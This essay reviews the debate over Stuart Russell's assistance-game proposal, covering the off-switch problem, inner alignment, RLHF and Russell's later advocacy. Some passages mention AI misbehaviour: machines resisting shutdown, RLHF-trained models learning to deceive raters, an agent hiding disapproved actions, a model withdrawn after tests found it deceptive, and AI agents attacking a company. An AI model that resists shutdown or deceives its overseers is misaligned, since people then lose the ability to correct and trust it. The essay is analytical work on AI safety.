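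Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in 2022, in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell objected to the charge that he had only replaced the problem of writing down human preferences with the problem of writing down a rule for learning them. He argued that someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number makes real progress by writing a method for finding it. Yudkowsky agreed that the rule was almost certainly much simpler than the preferences, but argued that if the rule is slightly wrong, the machine will learn the wrong thing and still have no reason to let anyone switch it off. Russell maintained that the machine would eventually let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper.

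The two sides were closer on the mathematics than this suggests. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell granted that a machine that can never resolve its uncertainty about the objective will act as if it had a fixed one, the average of the possibilities. His machines behave differently only if they might get more evidence. So Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty doesn't provide a separate safeguard if the learner is badly designed, and Russell's claim that his machines will "necessarily defer" is too strong. Shah is right that the idea still has some use, since a machine with sensible starting beliefs would defer most when it understands people least.

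The machine can also fail when it has not ruled out the truth. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) analysed a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so it assumes that she acts as she would if she were alone. At one point, the shape she wants allows only one sensible move, and the other shape allows two, including the same one. Seeing her make that move raises the robot's confidence in the right shape from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If its confidence starts at 30%, it reaches only 46%, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. No move she can make will stop it. Never assigning the right shape zero probability doesn't help her, because the robot finishes the structure before it has learned enough.

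Lazarski and Fisac propose a solution based on assistance games. If the person chooses her moves partly to inform the robot, and the robot interprets them that way, one move can settle the question. They prove this for a special class of games. The result supports Russell's decision to go beyond inverse reinforcement learning and shows how much the solution depends on the robot's model of the person.

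Turner had worried that the whole approach required designers to get "component after component" nearly right. To learn what someone wants, a machine needs a good account of that person's mistakes and beliefs. It also has to identify the person correctly in its own model of the world, which may not divide things up as we do. Turner granted that it would be silly to attack a research plan by listing unsolved problems, since research exists to solve them, but he wanted a design that would fail more gently.

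### Machines that people train and do not program

Shah's broadest objection was about how powerful machines would be built. He thought learning alone might be enough, without the breakthroughs Russell expected, and that OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be working on that assumption. If so, researchers would reward a system for good results in training instead of writing its goals, and it might end up pursuing something else that earned the same rewards. This is known as the inner alignment problem. Because of it, a researcher could build uncertainty about human preferences into the training objective and still get a system without that uncertainty.

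Russell writes little in the book about controlling machines whose workings nobody understands. A reader of Shah's newsletter quoted what he said was its only paragraph on the subject. If that were the task, Russell writes, "we would be toast". He thought it fortunate that the task was instead to design the machine properly from the start. In *If We Succeed*, published in 2022, he still expected the field to swing back towards logic and probability within a decade. Shah's guess about the route AI would take has been better so far, and the most serious gap in Russell's solution is how little it offers for the poorly understood machines that now need one.

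Russell's first objection in the 2022 exchange partly answers this. Yudkowsky's side had said that nobody knew how to make a modern AI play an assistance game. Russell replied that this was true only of systems made purely by deep learning. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, combines a trained network with an old-fashioned search through possible moves, and future systems might deliberately combine the two for safety.

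### Whether preferences are the right target

Some philosophical critics reject Russell's first principle, that the machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes what it calls the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent what people value and that being rational means satisfying them as fully as possible. It argues that preferences leave out much of what our values mean to us, and that some values can't be placed on a single scale. It proposes that an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate those standards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a ranking of outcomes doesn't show why someone ranks them that way. Economists have tried to fix this by, for example, discounting choices made under addiction, but this requires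 an idea of a good choice that the ranking doesn't supply.

Russell defines preferences so broadly that the charge of leaving values out is not quite fair. The point about reasons is harder to answer, because his machine has to learn from behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from a considered value or from a habit the person regrets. He admits much of this. In *If We Succeed* he asks whether a machine should serve a person as she is in 2022 or as she will be in 2035, and warns that it might gradually change her preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Serving more than one person is harder still. In the book he imagines a household robot that nobody would buy, because it weighs everyone's welfare equally and leaves for Somalia, where people need it more. Standards for a robot's role would handle that case better than a sum of preferences, but people would still have to agree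 on them.

### The research before and after the book

The book publicised a research programme that was already under way. Russell had proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, June 2016) defined what Russell now calls the assistance game and proved that a person does better in it by teaching the robot than by acting as if it were not there. A group led by Alan Fern had published a similar model in 2014. Berkeley launched CHAI in August 2016, with a recommendation from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for about $5.6 million over five years, and the off-switch paper followed in November. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve assistance games with exponentially less computation. CHAI always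 studied other problems too, and Shah mentioned fellow students there who worked on robustness and transparency.

The clearest change after 2019 is in Russell and Norvig's textbook. In the opening chapter of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 2021, they tell students that the standard model is "probably not the right model in the long run". Four later chapters have new material on the off-switch game, assistance games, inverse reinforcement learning and the difficulty of inferring preferences. They also admit that almost all the technical content still follows the standard model, because almost all research does. The book reaches a great many students, but Russell was revising his own work, so the change is poor evidence that he persuaded anyone else.

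The experiments are better evidence that the idea can work. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, built an assistant that helps someone construct a house in a Minecraft-like world without seeing the plan. This experiment had more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier ones had fewer than twenty. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the blocks it placed early on were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The team then extended AlphaZero with a network that predicts the plan and the person's next move, and used those predictions to search ahead.

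With a simulated partner, this assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. A second assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, built about 3% and saved the partner only four actions. Real participants rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that the first assistant would remove other misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

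This experiment shows that assistance games can be useful and computationally practical, but it is much weaker evidence that they are safe. Nobody tried to switch the assistant off. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant started with roughly the right beliefs about what people might want, which Carey and Yudkowsky think designers can't count on.

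Laidlaw and colleagues ended with a plan for training language models in the same way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied assistance games to language models without further training. Their system lists several things a user might mean and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then predicts how the user might answer a possible question, and asks it only if the likely improvement is worth the user's trouble. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained to ask for clarification, which satisfied 44%. The users were simulated, and the task tests whether an assistant understands the user,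 not whether it resists control.

The same experiments included ordinary reasoning models, which asked for clarification less often when allowed more reasoning effort. This is evidence against the hope that models will develop the caution Russell wants simply by improving. Both systems also fit his reply to Yudkowsky, since each puts a trained network inside a decision procedure that people designed. But the procedure can't guarantee that the network has no unwanted goals.

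### How close chatbot training comes

AI companies used a different method to learn people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that score well. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of the method in 2017, a year after the first assistance-game paper and independently of it. Russell had predicted in the book that machines that learn what people want would make a great deal of money. He was right about the demand, and companies met it without the wholesale change in the field that Hanson thought was too much to ask.

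Like the three principles, RLHF aims at what people prefer and takes human behaviour as its evidence, in the form of choices between answers. It departs from them over uncertainty. Once the second model has learned to predict ratings, the first is trained to maximise a fixed score, which is the standard model with a better objective. In *If We Succeed*, Russell says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about preferences keeps flowing from people to the machine while it runs. In RLHF, most of that information arrives during training. A user can still correct a chatbot in conversation, but the method doesn't make the chatbot treat its objective as uncertain.

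The score also measures whether people approve of an answer, not whether it helps them. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people who can be fooled into rating a bad answer highly will reward deception, and that scoring one reply at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the machine gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on what she wants. This is true in the mathematics, but in Laidlaw and colleagues' plan for language models, the reward would come from another model's judgement, which could also be wrong.

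Turner had preferred Christiano's approval-directed agent, which is nearer to RLHF. Such an agent predicts how a person would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the one with the highest rating. Turner expected prediction errors to make the agent less useful without turning it against us. A commenter objected that it would have a reason to hide whatever the person would disapprove of. RLHF also differs from approval-directed agents in an important way, because its training pushes the model to maximise a score, which Turner liked those agents for avoiding.

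Some later work on RLHF does model uncertainty about the score. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a system that chooses which answers to show people according to how much it would learn from their ratings, and suggests that the method could need a thousand times less data. The mathematics is close to Russell's second principle, but the uncertainty is used to make training cheaper, not to make the finished model defer to anyone.

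AI companies do something similar to what Russell proposed, but there is little sign that they got the idea from him. Researchers who explicitly build on assistance games are mostly at universities, including Berkeley, Princeton, Oxford and the National University of Singapore. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the method was still "poorly studied" for training AI assistants, and that researchers had largely dismissed it for complex tasks because the computation looked impossible.

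## Russell's public advocacy after the book

Russell was campaigning before he wrote the book, but his early requests were modest. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) invited readers to support research on controlling machines more intelligent than the people who set their objectives. Ten years later, he wanted governments to require AI models to pass a safety certification before going on the market.

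### The Reith Lectures

The BBC broadcast Stuart Russell's four Reith Lectures, "Living with Artificial Intelligence", in December 2021. The lectures have run almost every year since 1948. Russell was the first computer scientist to give them, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021).

The first lecture, "The Biggest Event in Human History", summarised the book's case against the standard model and its hopes that safe AI could raise living standards. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary on a socialist website, reports that Russell also made a more political point. Critics call corporations profit-maximising algorithms, but he thought it silly to blame them, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules", and wanted to change the rules instead.

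The New Statesman (2021) called the lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying". Its review and Church Times' *Radio review* (2021) both picked out social media as the main example. Russell said designers expected their algorithms to earn clicks by showing people what they already liked. He said the algorithms also learned to earn clicks by changing people, because it is easier to choose content for a more predictable person, and users with extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable". Scott Alexander had thought this part of the book poorly supported and had worried that readers would miss Russell's qualifications. The New Statesman quoted the qualifier "seemed" but then added, "We've all witnessed the results."

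The second lecture, on warfare, expanded a few pages of the book's chapter on misuse. Russell argued for a treaty banning weapons that find, choose and kill people without human supervision. He mainly feared that such weapons would become cheap enough for anyone to buy. In 2017 he had helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones. Russian commentators said the technology was thirty years away, and a Turkish company produced an autonomous weapon three weeks later. He was still hopeful about a ban, because governments had already agreed to treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and blinding lasers.

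This lecture drew the most detailed criticism. Keith Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a paper for a 2022 conference on cyber warfare, objected that the BBC had promised a talk on AI's future role in war but broadcast a case against one kind of weapon. Russell never mentioned supply chains or the use of AI to help commanders make decisions, which Scott thought armies were much more likely to want. Scott also timed the programme and found that Russell spoke for 74% of it, while an air commodore and the head of AI at the Ministry of Defence's laboratory had less than two minutes each. He called Russell's wish to stop all research in the field "arguably naïve", because adversaries would carry on and nobody would learn how to defend against them.

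The complaint about balance is fair, though people don't usually expect balance from a lecture. The complaint about research overstates what Russell wanted. Citing the lecture, he later told a UK parliamentary committee that his case was "not about the general morality of defence research". That still leaves Scott's best point, that a country can hardly learn to stop these weapons without studying them.

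The third lecture dealt with jobs and reused an example from the book. If paintbrushes were one hair wide, painting a house would take lifetimes and nobody would employ house painters. Wider brushes make the work cheap enough for many people to want it, and employment rises. But with a team of painting robots, a few people can paint every house, and employment falls. Russell expected general-purpose AI to bring nearly every part of the economy to the point where further automation reduces employment. The only near-term remedy he knew of was redistribution.

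Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), an essay by someone who had attended the first lecture, called predictions of mass unemployment or total leisure "historically illiterate", because new technologies change what societies do and don't simply replace workers. Russell's curve already allows for this, since most earlier technologies would sit on its rising side. He needs to show that AI could do the new jobs too. He put that argument more simply in an interview for the World Economic Forum (2022), where he asked how many people would keep their jobs if everyone had a more cheerful twin who worked for nothing.

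According to UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), Russell recorded his last Reith Lecture at the National Innovation Centre for Data and used it to present his three principles. The EU had asked him whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could become real law, and he had said they were unworkable. Prospect pointed out that Asimov wrote most of his robot stories to show how such rules go wrong, and wondered whether Russell's three would do any better. On the socialist website's account, Russell said that a machine must always let people switch it off, but the off-switch game cannot guarantee this.

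Russell also said in the lecture that companies had good financial reasons to follow his principles, because a disaster would be expensive, but that the rewards for being first gave them a reason not to. He therefore wanted codes of conduct. APC, a network that campaigns on internet policy, argued in a commentary that this was too optimistic. It doubted that the United States and China would cooperate as he hoped, and noted that most poorer countries would have no real say.

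### The pause letter and the Senate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell was one of the first to sign. The signatories called on governments to impose the pause if the companies would not stop. They also called for dedicated regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm, and auditing and certification.

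No leading company agreed to those terms. Russell noted on a World Economic Forum podcast that OpenAI had said it would not be training GPT-5, but that was the company's own decision, which it could reverse at any time.

The letter cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who objected that the letter focused on imaginary minds and left out the harm that companies were already doing. Dihal had made much the same complaint about the book. But Russell's concerns did apply to existing systems. He told CNN (2023) that nobody could tell whether large language models were safe, because nobody understood how they worked. "We don't know if they reason", he said, or whether they had learned goals of their own.

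In July 2023, Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. His demands were more specific than the letter's. He called for a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms deciding to kill human beings, and a kill switch triggered when a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. He also wanted companies to have to withdraw systems that break the rules, for example by defaming real people or helping terrorists make biological weapons, and a federal agency to enforce these requirements. He expected developers to reply that some of the requirements were technically too hard to meet, and told the senators that this was no excuse.

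This kill switch would have to work whatever the machine believed, unlike the off switch in the book. That requirement is closer to what Carey had recommended. Russell still supported his own design. He told the senators that researchers would eventually develop provably safe forms of AI, which the law could then require, but until then regulation would have to keep AI safe.

Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain in September 2023, with a new cover and afterword. The publisher's text in CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) introduces Russell as the 2021 Reith lecturer, so by then Penguin was using the lectures to promote the book. Penguin also promises readers a way "to guarantee that machines pursue our objectives, not theirs".

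### Red lines and a prohibition

Russell is the founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before an intergovernmental summit on AI. The association wants guarantees that AI systems will behave safely and ethically, and it works on both policy and research. In September 2025, CHAI helped launch an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things AI must never do or be used for.

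A month later, Russell signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 130,000 people have signed. Russell denied that this was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and said it simply required adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition has a condition for ending it, but nobody yet knows how to meet it, so the statement would amount to a ban for a company that wanted to build superintelligence now.

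In the book, Russell was sceptical about banning AI research. He argued that the technology was too valuable to give up, and that progress happened mostly on whiteboards, where nobody could tell in advance which equations to forbid. The second reason was much weaker by 2023, because the most capable systems needed training runs with enormous amounts of computing power, which only a few companies could afford and which governments could find and count.

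### The 2026 interviews

In June 2026, the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) carried Russell's warning that humanity was losing control of AI. By September, such warnings were no longer unusual. *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026), in International Business Times UK, reported that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all backed a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Alex Turner, who had found Russell's solution unconvincing in 2019, gave a similar warning after leaving Google DeepMind. In International Business Times' *AI Companies Are Warning About Frontier Development* (2026), Russell said people should take the executives' warnings seriously.

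Russell was interviewed just after OpenAI abandoned a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), in Ukrainian, gives the fullest account of the interview. It reports that Russell criticised the slowdown that Anthropic's leaders had proposed and asked for compulsory state certification before release. He compared AI models to passenger aircraft, which are not allowed to fly without long testing and a safety certificate.

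The headline came from Russell's comments on the word "alignment", which he said he had first used in 2014 and now regretted using. People had taken it to mean that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he considered unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run.

This largely restates the book's case for machines that stay uncertain, though it sounds like a retreat from the guarantee on the book's cover. Russell had made the same case to Quanta Magazine (2020) a few months after publication. The guarantee was meant to cover how a machine behaves while it is unsure. He had already told Quanta Magazine (2015), when he was promoting "provably aligned" AI, that the phrase was deliberately provocative because proof and human values seem incompatible.

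Russell also does not think safety requires getting every value right. Replying to an essay in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* about the world's conflicting moral traditions, he wrote that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly "and still have no catastrophic impact on humanity".

The demand for certification is harder to assess than the remark about alignment. Aircraft regulators can certify a plane because engineers understand why planes fail. Russell says that nobody understands large language models this way. A certificate that required only passing tests might have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI's own tests stopped it without a law, and a more deceptive model might pass. If a certificate required proof of safety, no current model would qualify, so certification would in effect be a ban.

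### How much his demands changed

In *Human Compatible*, Russell treated redesigning AI as the main task, but by 2023 most of what he asked for in public was regulation. This shift began before ChatGPT. He had been campaigning against autonomous weapons since about 2014, and in 2019 he said that a safe design would not be enough unless somebody stopped people from building unsafe ones. In an October 2021 *Guardian* interview, which the Michael Dukakis Institute republished, he called for international treaties on AI development.

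Russell also kept promoting his technical programme. In *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, a talk he gave at UC Irvine after the Reith Lectures, he was still arguing for a new, provably beneficial kind of AI. The biggest change was that he now wanted regulation to come first. In 2019 he had hoped that researchers would adopt a better design on its merits and because it would sell, but by 2023 he wanted the law to hold companies back until they had one.

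### Whether the book changed public opinion

Public concern about AI has grown a great deal since 2019, but the timing does not suggest that the book caused it. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In November 2021, two years after publication, 37% said it did. In December 2022, a year after the Reith Lectures and two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the figure was 38%. By August 2023 it was 52%. The question isn't about superintelligence, and the lectures were aimed at a British audience, so these polls can't rule out a smaller effect. Still, if the book had changed many people's minds, the polls should have shown some sign of it before ChatGPT appeared.

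An August 2026 profile in Air Mail gives the same order of events. It says Russell had been warning people for decades and "No one much listened" until ChatGPT and its rivals arrived, when his warnings reached everyone "from Donald Trump to Xi Jinping".

Other people's warnings probably had more influence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He said he had changed his mind because machines more intelligent than people no longer seemed decades away. Bengio's case is better evidence, because he called *Human Compatible* essential reading in 2019 but began warning the public about losing control of AI only in 2023. If the book didn't turn such a sympathetic reader into a campaigner, it probably didn't turn many others into campaigners either.

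Russell was also not the first well-known person to raise the alarm. CSER, a research centre that studies threats to humanity, wrote in its notice for a talk he gave in Cambridge some years before the book that the news was already "full of dire warnings" from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The wave of concern in September 2026 came largely from inside the industry. PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) traced it to Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI and wrote that companies understood the risks and were going ahead anyway. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) listed the planned speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face.

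The book's own contribution is easier to find among people who were already concerned. The pause letter cites it in a footnote listing about a dozen works, including *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*. The book probably also helped Russell get the Reith Lectures, although he might have been invited anyway because he wrote the field's main textbook. When journalists and senators wanted someone to explain the danger in 2023, he already had a clear explanation that used the story of King Midas, and he was still using it in October 2026.
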